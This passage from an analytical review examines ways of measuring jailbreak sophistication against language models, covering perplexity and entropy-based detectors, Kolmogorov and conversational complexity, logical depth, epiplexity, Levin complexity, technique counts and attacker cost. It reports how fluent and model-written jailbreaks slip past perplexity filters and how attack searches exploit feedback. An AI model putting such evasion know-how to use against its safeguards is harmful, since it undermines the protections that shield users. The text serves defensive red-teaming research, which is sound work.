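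The 3,000 records come from only 100 prompts, each counted for six models and five thresholds. Pratap and colleagues define the attacks they study as fluent text with perplexity in the ordinary range, so a detector of improbable text could hardly have caught them. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, but Granite 4.1 complied with 56, which is the more informative result. Fluent jailbreaks from public sources still work on some recent models, and perplexity cannot distinguish the prompts that work from harmless text.

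Attacks that other programs write or refine give similar results. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), a filter based on GPT-2 left the success rate of one rewriting attack on Qwen2.5-7B unchanged at 57%, while a classifier that judged the content of the prompt cut the rate to 32%. *NeuronFuzz* (2026) alters a few sensitive words in jailbreak templates, and a perplexity filter reduced its success rate by only 2 to 8 percentage points across five models.

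*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) trains an attacker model to write short adversarial prompts and examines how their perplexity relates to their success. Perplexity was a poor predictor of failure unless it exceeded 100, and some prompts above that level still worked.

Optimised suffixes are a partial exception, because even the fluent ones leave traces in the token probabilities. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, collected 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five search methods, several of which aim for readable text, and paired them with 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have about the same perplexity as the fluent attacks. They calculated how often a detector would rank a random attack above a random harmless prompt, where 0.5 is no better than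 guessing.

Whole-prompt perplexity scored between 0.46 and 0.51 on the six models tested. The matching guarantees scores like these, so they do not show how perplexity would perform on ordinary traffic. But the best windowed versions scored between 0.77 and 0.91 on the same prompts.

The researchers' own method did better still on most of the models. It follows the model's uncertainty about the next token and keeps a running total of how far this exceeds a baseline:

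$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

Here $Z_t$ is the excess at token $t$, which is negative when the model is more certain than usual. A brief spike soon fades from the total, but a long stretch of slightly raised uncertainty builds up until it triggers an alarm. On Llama 2 7B this method scored 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the best windowed filter. Applying the same running total to each token's surprisal raised the score to 0.92. Perplexity loses most of this information by averaging over tokens.

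This result is useful to defenders, at least against suffixes on models of that generation. But as a measure of sophistication, the method has the same weakness as the original filters. It detects one family of attack but doesn't measure the work behind it, so a suffix that took a minute to find could produce the same signal as one that took a week.

A low perplexity score also means something different now than it did in 2023. Jain and colleagues' search program could not make its suffixes both fluent and effective, but an attacker model now writes fluently by default. If the average perplexity of jailbreaks in an archive has fallen since 2023, attackers might have become more skilled, or they might have switched to tools that write ordinary prose.

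## Compression and information content as measures

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is per token. Adding up the surprise of every token instead measures how much information the whole text contains. By this measure, a page of ordinary prose can be more complex than a line of gibberish, because it takes more information to reproduce.

### The shortest description of a text

In theory, the information content of a text is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, gives the standard definition, which can be written as

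$$K_U(x) = \min\{\,|\pi| : U(\pi) = x\,\}$$

where $x$ is the text, $\pi$ is a program, $|\pi|$ is its length in bits, and $U$ is the reference machine, meaning the computer or programming language that runs it. A million repetitions of "ab" have a low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. The first million digits of pi look just as random, but a short program can calculate them.

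No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every text. If one could, someone could use it to write a short program that checks texts in order of length and prints the first one with a complexity above a million bits. This search program might be only a few thousand bits long, which is a contradiction, because by definition no program under a million bits can print that text.

It is possible to find upper limits, because any program that prints a text shows that the text's complexity is no higher than the program's length. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that more computation may later lower such a limit. File compressors provide a quick one. For any lossless compressor $C$, as *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (2026) explains,

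$$K(x) \le |C(x)| + c_C$$

where $|C(x)|$ is the compressed size and $c_C$ is a constant that depends only on the compressor. The common compressor zlib replaces repeated passages with pointers to earlier copies and gives frequent symbols shorter codes. If a note asks a house-sitter to water the plants on Monday and then repeats the sentence for Friday, most of the repetition can become a pointer. But zlib cannot recognise the digits of pi, so its estimate for them is far too high.

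A language model can also act as a compressor. Every possible text can be assigned its own stretch of the line from 0 to 1, as wide as the probability that the model gives the text. A binary number that falls within a stretch identifies the text, and wider stretches need fewer digits. With the token probabilities in the earlier example, "Please water the plants" has a probability of 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or one in a thousand. Its negative log-probability, −log₂ 0.001, is about 10 bits. Pass proves that the shortest suitable number is always less than 2 bits longer than the text's negative log-probability.

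For a language model, however, the constant $c_C$ has to cover the model itself. Llama 2 7B has about seven billion weights, which take more than 100 billion bits at ordinary precision, so we can infer almost nothing about a prompt's absolute Kolmogorov complexity from a score of 100 bits. Pass avoids this problem by making the language model the reference machine. The score then measures how much information the prompt adds to what the model already encodes about language.

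### Total bits and average bits

A text's total information and its perplexity come from the same token probabilities. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{total bits} = n \log_2 \text{PPL}$$

A 100-token prompt with a perplexity of 20 carries about 432 bits of information (100 tokens × 4.32 bits per token). A 20-token prompt with a perplexity of 400 carries about 173 bits (20 × 8.64). The longer prompt contains two and a half times as much information, even though the shorter one is much stranger per token.

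Adding ordinary text to a prompt can lower its average information per token, but it raises the total. Surrounding the earlier 20-token string of perplexity 5,000 with 180 tokens of prose raises the total from 246 bits to about 1,024. But three quarters of those bits come from the harmless prose, so an attacker could double a prompt's score by pasting in unrelated text.

A compression ratio, compressed size divided by original size, is an average like perplexity. Writing the same paragraph twice hardly changes the compressed size but cuts the ratio by almost half.

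### Conversational length and complexity

*Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo; preprint 2024, journal version 2025) uses total information to estimate how much effort it takes to get harmful output from a model. The score covers the user's whole side of a conversation, so a request spread over ten messages counts as one attack.

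Their simpler measure, conversational length, adds up the lengths of the user's messages. In their example, a user asks for the capital of France and then "What is its population?" The two questions total 53 characters, or 424 bits at 8 bits per character.

Conversational complexity adds up the Kolmogorov complexity of each message, given the conversation so far:

$$CC = K_U(u_1) + K_U(u_2 \mid h_1) + \dots + K_U(u_n \mid h_{n-1})$$

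Here $u_i$ is the user's $i$-th message, $h_{i-1}$ is everything either side wrote before it, and the reference machine $U$ is the user. The question about population carries little information once Paris has been mentioned. Since nobody can run a program on a user, Burden and colleagues estimate each term as the negative log-probability of the message under Llama 2 7B.

They then define a minimum for each measure, taken over all possible conversations that lead a model $M$ to a given output $o$:

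$$MCC(o) = \min_{C}\,\{\,K_U(\text{user's side of } C) : M(C) = o\,\}$$

Minimum conversational length is defined the same way, with length in place of complexity. Burden and colleagues later let $o$ stand for any series of harmful outputs. A low minimum means that a user can reach the harmful output with little information, which they interpret as a sign of "less sophisticated" input and a more vulnerable model. Nobody can search all conversations, so in practice they use the lowest value in a dataset.

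The minimum describes the model rather than any particular attack. If a model answers a blunt question about a crime, its minimum for that answer is low, even if other people have used elaborate jailbreaks to get the same answer. *Prompting Complexity* (Cosma, 2026) defines a similar quantity as the length of the shortest plausible prompt that makes a fixed model produce a target text, and extends it to any output that meets a specification. A program could find this prompt by trying every prompt up to the model's maximum input length, but Pass points out that the only known method takes exponential time.

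Burden and colleagues convert complexity into risk by giving each conversation a weight of 2 to the power of minus its complexity:

$$\text{Risk}(U, M) = \sum_{C} 2^{-CC(C)} \cdot \text{Harm}(C)$$

Each additional bit halves the weight, so the simplest harmful conversations should account for most of the total.

### Results from 39,000 attacks

The data came from Anthropic. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 crowdworkers to make an AI assistant behave badly, and collected 38,961 conversations. They assigned the workers at random to one of four types of model, without telling them which:

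- a plain language model with no safety measures
- a model given examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation, which Burden and colleagues call context distillation
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)
- a rejection-sampling system, which generates 16 answers and keeps the two that a separate model rates least harmful

An automatic scorer rated the harmfulness of the assistant's replies. Burden and colleagues labelled the most harmful fifth of conversations "harmful" and the least harmful fifth "harmless". The harmful conversations tended to be longer and more complex, although the two groups overlapped considerably.

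The researchers also trained a classifier to identify harmful conversations from length and complexity alone. They report its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model type | Harmful | Harmless | AUROC | Lowest complexity of a harmful conversation (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,401 | 361 | 0.818 | 43.7 |
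| Context distillation | 6,211 | 1,385 | 0.737 | 52.5 |
| RLHF | 158 | 3,580 | 0.622 | 56.8 |
| Rejection sampling | 22 | 2,467 | 0.455 | 73.5 |

The classifier worked best on the model with no safety measures, where an attacker needs the least ingenuity. Burden and colleagues suggest that it did worse on the two best-protected models because harmful examples were rare. That is plausible for the rejection sampling model, which had only 22 harmful examples. But for the RLHF model, the classifier's probability estimates were also slightly less accurate than always assuming the average rate of harm.

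The first row of the table shows how the risk weight works. The simplest harmful conversation with the plain model had a complexity of 43.7 bits, which gives it a weight of 2^−43.7, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ (one in 14 trillion). In it, the user made a four-word request for explicit sexual talk. It supplied 61% of the total weight of the plain model's harmful conversations, which is consistent with the idea that the simplest one dominates. With context distillation, the simplest conversation supplied only 23%. These totals leave out the harm term, so sexual chat counts as much as advice on hiding a body.

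The one in 14 trillion figure is the probability Llama 2 assigns to those exact words. If there were a thousand equally likely ways to word the same request, the probability of seeing the request in any of those wordings would be a thousand times higher, and its complexity would be about 10 bits lower. Long messages can usually be reworded in far more ways than short ones, so the measure overstates how much information a long attack needs.

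### Complexity or length?

Conversational complexity overlaps too much with conversational length by Campbell and Fiske's standard. The correlation between them was 0.949, so length alone accounts for about 90% of the variation in complexity. This is largely because almost every additional token adds some bits, and ordinary English varies much less in bits per token than conversations vary in length. The classifier used both measures together, so its scores do not show whether complexity adds anything beyond length.

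The same problem affects Burden and colleagues' detailed analysis of the journalist Kevin Roose's long conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. They report that complexity rose sharply when Roose introduced the idea of a "shadow self" and asked about destructive acts, and dropped when he changed the subject. But their example of a complex question has more than twenty words, compared with six in their simple one, so some of the increase may only reflect longer questions.

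The harm score may also favour long conversations. Anthropic's released data give each conversation the score of its most harmful reply, so each additional reply is another chance for a harmful one. If each reply independently had a 10% chance of crossing a given harm threshold, 10% of conversations with one reply would cross it, compared with 34% of those with four, even if the users' messages were equally sophisticated. Ganguli and colleagues found that using the mean score instead made little difference to their results, but they compared models, not conversations of different lengths.

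Some attacks in the dataset took very little thought. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that some workers, who were paid by the task, reused one template for insults and changed only the target and the first letter. Conversational complexity counts the full template every time, although its author only had to think of it once. The researchers also found role-play attacks in their own informal testing that were missing from the released data. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the measure would treat the more inventive families of attack.

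### Three routes to the same answer

Burden and colleagues illustrate their measure with three conversations that all end with the same dangerous instructions, and they estimate the complexity of each in several ways. One conversation uses a long cover story about a film, which they say takes creativity and planning. Another uses a short coded string, which they say requires "specialized knowledge or tools". The third is a plain two-message chat that needs hardly any effort.

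| Estimate (bits) | Cover story | Coded string | Plain chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed text | 2,224 | 128 | 504 |
| zlib | 1,480 | 128 | 408 |
| GPT-2 | 354 | 108 | 103 |
| GPT-3 | 313 | 115 | 100 |
| Llama 2 7B | 352 | 134 | 115 |

All three language models give the plain chat the lowest score, as the researchers' argument requires. But GPT-2 scores the coded string only 5 bits higher, about the information in one token of ordinary prose, so one more word in the chat could reverse the order. The compressor zlib does reverse it, scoring the plain chat more than three times as high as the coded string. Zlib cannot shorten the coded string, but the string has so few characters that its score stays low.

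The cover story scores about three times as high as the coded string under every language model except Llama 2, where it scores more than two and a half times as high. Many people could write a film plot in a few minutes, but devising a code that a model will understand and its safety training will miss takes some knowledge of how models work. Total bits therefore seem to rank the two prompts in the wrong order for difficulty of invention.

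In the measure's defence, a gap of 5 bits gives the plain chat 32 times the risk weight of the coded string, because the weight halves with every bit. A developer who wants to fix the most accessible weakness first would therefore start with the right one. But the ratio depends heavily on which model supplies the probabilities. The gap is 15 bits under GPT-3 and 19 under Llama 2, which makes the ratio about 33,000 and 524,000 respectively.

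### The choice of reference machine

In the classical theory, switching to another universal machine changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed constant, as *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) explains. That constant is trivial for a gigabyte of data, but it may be larger than the whole score for a 100-bit prompt. The bound no longer applies when a language model replaces the universal machine. Cosma notes that the same text may take few bits to encode with one model, while with another it takes many or is unreachable.

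Burden and colleagues' definition uses the user as the reference machine, which is one of its most attractive features because what is hard for one person may be easy for another. But their estimate uses Llama 2 for everyone, so a plain request in Finnish would probably score too high, as many did with the perplexity filter. They acknowledge that Llama 2 may misjudge human complexity and that they studied only English, but report that small pilot tests with GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 gave similar results.

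The measure is even less suited to copied prompts. The film cover story takes about 350 bits to compose from scratch. If someone posts it in an online archive of 1,024 jailbreaks, a user with access to the archive needs only 10 bits to specify it, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The text is the same, but its risk weight should rise from about 10⁻¹⁰⁶ to roughly one in a thousand. Publishing a high-complexity attack therefore creates a low-complexity route to it, which a score based only on the wording will miss.

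Burden and colleagues recognise that people may deliberately write complex prompts, in which case the weights would understate the risk, but they argue that the risk function still gives an upper limit on the true risk, up to a constant. That guarantee applies only to exact Kolmogorov complexity. Language models and compressors tend to overestimate complexity, which makes the weights too low, so the calculated risk may not be an upper limit.

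Estimates of information content may differ on which of two kinds of text is more complex. Creanga and Dinu (2026) measured 200 samples of human- and machine-written text in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*. Their gzip ratio is compressed size divided by original size, so a higher score means more complex text, as it does on their other measure.

| Text | gzip ratio | GPT-2 perplexity |
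|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.541 | 40.0 |
| Machine | 0.587 | 30.2 |

Machine-generated text was more complex than human text when measured with gzip, but less complex when measured with GPT-2. Creanga and Dinu suggest that language models choose probable continuations while drawing on a wider vocabulary than people do. The wider vocabulary reduces repetition, which makes the text harder to compress, while the probable continuations make it easier for GPT-2 to predict. Differences in length might also contribute, because short texts give gzip less repetition to exploit.

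The samples were not attacks, but the result matters for archives of jailbreaks. If attackers switch from writing prompts by hand to generating them with a model, the complexity of prompts in an archive could rise when measured by gzip and fall when measured by perplexity. A researcher could then report either trend, depending on which measure they chose.

### What a prompt adds

Pass argues that the length of a prompt does not capture its value, because a short hint can be decisive and a long prompt can be useless or harmful. His alternative is to measure how much the prompt $p$ raises the probability of a particular output $z$. For a model that answers without thinking first, this is

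$$\text{Val}(p; z) = \log_2 \frac{P(z \mid p)}{P(z)}$$

The idea also applies to jailbreaks, though Pass does not discuss them. If a model complies with a plain request 1% of the time and with a disguised version 50% of the time, the disguise scores log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. Padding the prompt with a recipe would not raise this score unless it made the model more likely to comply.

For models that think before answering, Pass also counts the thinking, adding one bit each time the number of thinking tokens doubles. A value of $b$ bits then means that producing the same output without the prompt typically takes $2^b$ times as many tokens. He tried this on twelve school mathematics problems, giving a small model the correct first step of each solution. The step helped consistently on six problems, but its effect on the other six was negligible, mixed or harmful. A prompt that looks useful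 to a reader may therefore be of little use to a particular model.

Prompt value measures a jailbreak's effect better than total bits do, but it does not measure how hard the jailbreak was to invent. A prompt copied from a forum has the same value as the original. The result also depends on what counts as the output. Pass warns that anyone can produce a huge value by putting a random string in both the prompt and the target output. For jailbreaks, the natural target is any harmful and useful answer, so the measure again needs a reliable judge.

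### Two studies with opposite conclusions

Burden and colleagues concluded that harmful conversations are more complex than harmless ones. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, a later study of two million conversations, found almost no difference in complexity between harmful and harmless ones. Cebrian worked on both studies.

Most of the disagreement probably arises because one method adds up complexity and the other averages it. Suppose one user sends a single 60-bit message and another sends five 60-bit messages. Burden and colleagues' method gives the second conversation five times the complexity of the first. Creo and colleagues scored each message separately, using an average log-likelihood and a compression ratio, so their method would treat the two users' messages as equally complex. In Creo and colleagues' data, a total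 would tend to count the extra length of the successful jailbreak messages as complexity, whereas the compression ratio made those messages look simpler.

The studies also compared different groups. Every conversation in Anthropic's data was an attempted attack, so "harmless" mostly meant the attack had failed. The later study's closest equivalent is its comparison of successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks, where every difference was negligible. Burden and colleagues used only the most and least harmful fifths of their data, which tends to exaggerate differences. Creo and colleagues' toxicity labels probably excluded politely worded attacks.

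Both results could therefore be correct. People who obtained harmful replies may have typed more in total, even if each message was much like anyone else's. One could test this by computing total bits for the later study's conversations and comparing only those of equal length.

The studies also reach opposite conclusions about escalation. Burden and colleagues found more highly complex conversations, including failed attacks, with the safety-trained models, and inferred that attackers' strategies are probably becoming more sophisticated in response to better defences. But Ganguli and colleagues collected all the conversations within about eight months and assigned workers to models at random, so the pattern is not evidence of a trend over the years. It could mean that people keep typing when a model resists them. Creo and colleagues followed one platform over time and found little change,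 at least in their averages.

Neither study has strong evidence for a power law. Burden and colleagues fitted curves in which the frequency of conversations is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, where $x$ is length or complexity. For the complexity of harmful conversations, $\alpha$ was 4.66, so conversations twice as complex are about 25 times rarer. For the length of harmless conversations, $\alpha$ was 13.8, so conversations twice as long are about 14,000 times rarer, and extreme lengths are very uncommon. Fitting an exponent also assumes a power law instead of testing for one. Burden and colleagues concede that their data cover too narrow a range to prove a power law, and they call the results only indicative.

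Creo and colleagues compared power laws with two alternatives, but their stated criterion is odd. They counted a case as a power law if the *p*-value was above 0.05 against both. A high *p*-value in this test means that the data do not show which distribution fits better, so a power law that fitted decisively better than both alternatives would have produced low *p*-values and failed. With samples this large, low *p*-values are likely whichever distribution fits better. Unless the researchers also checked which distribution fitted better, their 36 failures out of 36 do not rule out power laws.

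The two studies also tested mostly different quantities. A few people who send a hundred messages each can produce extreme totals without writing any unusual ones, so total bits could follow a power law even if the average does not.

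## Measures that separate structure from randomness

A problem with using total information to measure sophistication is that random text scores highest. A string of random characters contains more information than a carefully worded prompt of the same length, but it isn't more sophisticated. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) make the same objection to Kolmogorov complexity in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, using coin tosses as their example. Bennett argues in *Complexity in the Universe* that information content is better thought of as a measure of randomness. The information in a genome, for instance, comes partly from "frozen accidents", evolutionary choices that could just as well have gone another way.

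Theorists have proposed several measures that try to count only the structure.

### Sophistication and logical depth

Algorithmic sophistication divides the shortest description of a string into a pattern and the details that the pattern leaves open. For a form letter, the pattern would be the template and the details would be the name and date. Only the pattern counts towards the score. Moshe Koppel introduced the idea for infinite strings in the 1980s, and Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow later simplified it for finite ones. In the version given by Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*,

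$$\text{soph}_c(x) = \min_{p}\,\{\,|p| : U(p,d) = x \text{ and } |p| + |d| \le K(x) + c \text{ for some } d\,\}$$

where $p$ is a program for the pattern, $d$ is the data that supplies the details, $K(x)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the string, and $c$ is a small allowance in bits. The program $p$ must also produce an output for every possible $d$. Without that condition, $p$ could be a general-purpose interpreter and $d$ could be the whole program, so every string would score low.

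Bennett's logical depth measures time instead. It is roughly the time that a computer needs to produce the string from one of its shortest descriptions:

$$\text{depth}_c(x) = \min_{p}\,\{\,\text{time}(p) : U(p) = x \text{ and } |p| \le K(x) + c\,\}$$

Bennett calls a fossil deep because it could plausibly have come only from a long evolution. A rock of the same age may be shallow, because a computer could quickly simulate its uneventful history.

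Three strings of a million symbols show how the measures differ.

| String | Kolmogorov complexity | Sophistication | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter repeated | Low | Low | Low |
| Coin flips | About a million bits | Low | Low |
| The second million digits of pi | Low | Low | Possibly high |

The repeated letter is quick to print. The coin flips are too, because their only pattern is their length, so their shortest program is essentially a copy of them. But the short program for the digits of pi has to work through the first million digits before it prints any. Bennett thought this string might be deep, although nobody had proved that no short, fast program for it exists.

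None of the three has high sophistication. The known examples of highly sophisticated strings encode which computer programs eventually halt, a question that no program can answer in general.

Sophistication and depth are nearly the same quantity, although sophistication is a length and depth is a time. To compare them, Antunes and colleagues convert a running time into the length of the shortest program that runs for at least that long and then halts. They prove that the two measures then agree to within a small multiple of the logarithm of the string's length, as long as the allowance $c$ can shift by a similar amount. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (Bédard, 2020) shows that this agreement can fail when both measures may draw on an additional string, so it might also fail for a score that takes the target model as given.

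The conversion also shows why sophistication is a poor guide to practical effort. Even enormous running times convert to very short lengths, because a few lines of code can count to 10¹⁰⁰, which would take far longer than the age of the universe. A search that took a minute and one that took a year would convert to almost the same length. Effective complexity is closely related to sophistication, and Ay and colleagues prove that any string whose effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold must have astronomically large depth.

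No one can prove that a particular string has high sophistication, for a reason similar to the one that makes Kolmogorov complexity impossible to calculate. If there were proofs that some strings have a complexity above a large number of bits, $L$, a program shorter than $L$ bits could search for the first such proof and print its string, which would contradict the proof. A string's sophistication can't exceed its Kolmogorov complexity by more than a small amount, so a proof of high sophistication would also prove high complexity. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states that $L$ is often no more than a few thousand bits.

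Most single prompts are too short to reach that barrier, but Bennett says that depth becomes reasonably robust only for strings longer than a few thousand bits. For shorter strings, the choice of reference machine matters too much. The 100-token prompt in the earlier example carried about 432 bits. Sophistication is also unstable. Antunes and colleagues prove that for some strings, slightly increasing the allowance $c$ lowers the score by three quarters of the string's length.

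### Structure that a limited observer can learn

Finzi and colleagues' measure, epiplexity, assumes an observer with limited computing power. The output of a good random number generator has a short description, namely the generator and its starting value. But an observer who doesn't know the starting value and can't work it out in the time available has to treat the output as noise.

For a source of data $X$ and a time limit $T$, epiplexity is the length of the best program that runs within the limit:

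$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\,\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\,\}, \qquad S_T(X) = |P^*|$$

Each program $P$ assigns probabilities to the data. The length of $P$ is the number of bits needed to describe the pattern, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data once the pattern is known. A longer program reduces the total only if it saves more bits in specifying the data than it adds in length.

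Finzi and colleagues train a neural network on the data and estimate epiplexity from its learning curve. A simple version of the estimate adds up how far the network's prediction error at each step exceeds its final error. The total is small if the network learns everything at once or never learns anything, and large if it keeps improving for a long time.

Researchers measured epiplexity in cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule. They compared three rules whose programs are almost identical. A neural network quickly learned to predict rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, but made no progress on rule 30, which looks random. On rule 54, which produces a mixture of order and disorder, the network kept improving as it used more computation, so only this rule had high epiplexity.

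Applying epiplexity to short prompts would require two changes. First, the calculation would have to start from a model that already knows the language, or it would mostly measure the structure of English. Finzi and colleagues define a conditional version that allows this, though they do not focus on it. Second, the calculation would need many prompts from the same source. For a single prompt of 432 bits, a change to the model would usually take more bits to describe than it would save, so the best program would leave the model unchanged and the epiplexity would be near zero.

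Ten thousand prompts from one attack method might contain enough repetition to measure. The score would describe the method's output and could indicate how much a filter might learn from it. But a method devised in an afternoon could produce prompts with a lot of learnable structure.

### Describing an attack and finding one

Sophistication, depth and epiplexity all measure what it takes to describe, reproduce or predict a finished text, which can be very different from what it took to find that text.

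Suppose a safe opens with a password of three words, each from a list of 2,048. Someone who tries the combinations in alphabetical order may need 2,048³ (about 8.6 billion) attempts. The password itself is short, made of ordinary words, and quick to print, so its sophistication and depth are low. The same three words could appear on a shopping list, where no search was needed to find them, so a measure that uses only the text must score both the same.

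If a program can test combinations on the safe, the password can also be described as "the first combination in alphabetical order that opens the safe". This description would hardly get longer if the password had ten words instead of three, but finding the password would take vastly more attempts. Bennett uses a description of the same form to prove that deep strings exist. His short program searches for the first string of a given length that fast programs are very unlikely to produce, and it would take impossibly long to run.

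A jailbreak can also be described this way, as "the first string in this order that succeeds", with the target model and a judge in place of the safe. The description is short, and the difficulty is in how long the search takes.

An attacker who doesn't know the password can't choose a search order that puts it first, and an instruction specifying that order would have to contain the password. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (Adriaans, 2019) gives the example of "the first four-leaf clover I'll find this afternoon". Which clover this refers to depends on how the person searches, so the phrase doesn't describe an intrinsic property of any plant. Similarly, the effort needed to find a jailbreak depends on the search method as well as the target.

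### Levin complexity

Logical depth could take the safe into account, but erratically, because it considers only the shortest descriptions. A password counts as deep only if the instruction to search for it is shorter than the password itself. A three-word password contains only 33 bits, less than most programming languages need to specify a search, so it would probably count as shallow even though finding it takes billions of attempts.

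Levin complexity avoids this by adding the two costs together. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, an article first published in 1984, defines it in a form that can be written as

$$Kt(x \mid y) = \min_{p}\,\{\,|p| + \log_2 \text{time}(p,y) : U(p,y) = x\,\}$$

where $y$ is whatever the program may consult, such as the safe. If each attempt counts as one step and we ignore fixed overheads, the two ways to produce the password cost the same.

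| Program | Length (bits) | Log of running time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print the password | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| Try every combination | 0 | 33 | 33 |

The sum also measures how long it takes to find a program by search. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, describes a universal search that runs all programs side by side and gives a program of length $l$ a fraction $2^{-l}$ of the time. A program that needs $t$ steps finishes after about $2^l \times t$ steps in total, and the logarithm of that is $l + \log_2 t$. Each bit of the program that the searcher doesn't know doubles the total work, as does each doubling of the program's running time.

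Levin shows that trying candidates in order of increasing $Kt$ is the fastest way to solve any search problem with quickly checkable solutions, up to a constant factor. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, $Kt$ is computable. But according to the guide, the constant factors are so large that the search is impractical in this form.

$Kt$ also reflects how much feedback the target gives. Suppose the safe clicks whenever one of the words is right. A burglar can then find the words one at a time in at most 3 × 2,048 = 6,144 attempts, about 1.4 million times fewer than before, although the password is the same. Searches for machine-optimised suffixes depend on similar feedback, because they keep the changes that bring the model closer to complying.

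Unlike with a password, many different texts may work as a jailbreak. In Burden and colleagues' example, the cover story about a film carried about 350 bits, but its author did not have to search through 2³⁵⁰ stories, because a vast number of others would have worked just as well. The $Kt$ of one text can therefore greatly overstate how hard it is to find a jailbreak.

Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, deals with this by considering every acceptable solution to a task. He defines difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find one and verify it. Adapted to jailbreaks, a simplified version would be

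$$D(M) = \min_{x \in A(M)} Kt(x \mid M)$$

where $A(M)$ is the set of prompts that succeed against model $M$ at some required rate. Hernández-Orallo also adds the cost of repeated tests when results vary by chance, as they do when a model refuses a prompt once and complies the next time.

Like Burden and colleagues' minimum complexity, this describes the model rather than any one attack. To score a particular attack, one would have to add the length of the program that found it to the logarithm of the program's running time. Any successful search then gives an upper limit on the attack's difficulty, much as a file compressor gives an upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity. Nguyen and colleagues' suffix search tries up to 128,000 candidates, which adds about 17 bits to the score. The score also includes the logarithm of the time needed to test each candidate and the length of the search program.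 The program's length matters because the program contains ideas that somebody had to have before the search could begin.

Hernández-Orallo separates the difficulty of generating a solution from the difficulty of applying it, which closely matches the distinction between inventing an attack and using one. In one of his example tasks, the solver must output a long fixed text that it sees only after each try. A solver with no memory must already contain the whole text, while one that remembers the previous try can copy the text it saw. Similarly, once a jailbreak is published, every later attacker can copy it without having to invent it.

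### Counting techniques

A more practical way to describe a jailbreak's structure is to count the named techniques it combines, such as a fictional setting or a disclaimer. Like sophistication, the count leaves out the exact wording.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used GPT-4 to label the techniques in 16,854 prompts from public chat logs, and found 5,688 distinct techniques and an average of 6.26 per prompt. Prompts from three automated attack methods averaged between 3.93 and 4.68. The paper concluded that the users' prompts were "more adversarial" because they contained more techniques.

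The number of techniques in a prompt may not reliably measure sophistication. One collection of jailbreak templates averaged 6.57 techniques per prompt, slightly more than the chat logs, and anyone can paste a template. Longer prompts also have room for more techniques, so the count may partly measure length.

Whether more techniques make an attack harder to invent depends on how they work together. There are 52,360 ways to choose four techniques from the 35 that the researchers identified by hand, and 1,623,160 ways to choose six. If only one combination worked and partial combinations didn't help, an attack with six techniques could take 31 times as long to find as one with four. But if each correct technique visibly weakened the model's refusals, an attacker could add them one at a time and find all six in at most 195 attempts. And if two of the six would have been enough, the other four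 are unnecessary. Counting only the techniques an attack needs would therefore be more informative than counting all of them.

*h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) treats attacks as programs. It defines a small programming language whose building blocks transform a request, and uses a language model to write new combinations of them. Of the 15,891 attacks the model produced, 2,656 (about one in six) had an estimated success rate of 40% or more. These estimates are rough because the search tried each attack on just five requests, but they suggest that combining techniques is easy and that finding a combination that works is harder.

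The count also depends on which techniques have names. When Doumbouya and colleagues expressed the attacks using only two general-purpose building blocks, without the specialised ones, the attacks their search found were significantly less successful. A name for a useful trick shortens the description of every attack that uses it, so a search reaches those attacks sooner. An attack might count as five techniques instead of one if the language has no name for it.

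The best attacks against one model were rarely as effective against the other five. An attack combines the same number of techniques whichever model it targets, so that number cannot explain the difference.

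## The attacker's cost in queries, computation and money

Researchers can learn little from a finished prompt about the search that produced it, but they can measure the search itself in queries, computation or money. Security engineers have long used a similar measure called the work factor, which is the effort an attacker needs to break a system. They usually assume that the attacker knows how the system works. An attacker could break almost any system with enough effort, so engineers judge a system by whether breaking it is worth the effort.

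Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue that jailbreak research needs to measure the attacker's effort. In their example, one model writes a defamatory article as soon as a user asks, and another refuses nine times before it complies on the tenth. If the attacker is allowed ten attempts, the attack success rate is 100% for both models, although the second took ten times as many attempts.

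Unequal effort also distorts comparisons between attacks. *MT-JailBench* (2026) limited each of several multi-turn attacks to three retries per turn, ten interactions in total and no restarts. Some attacks depended on a large budget much more than others. An attack may therefore have a higher success rate only because it searched more.

### Cost per success

The simplest correction divides the average budget by the success rate:

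$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\bar b}{\text{ASR}}$$

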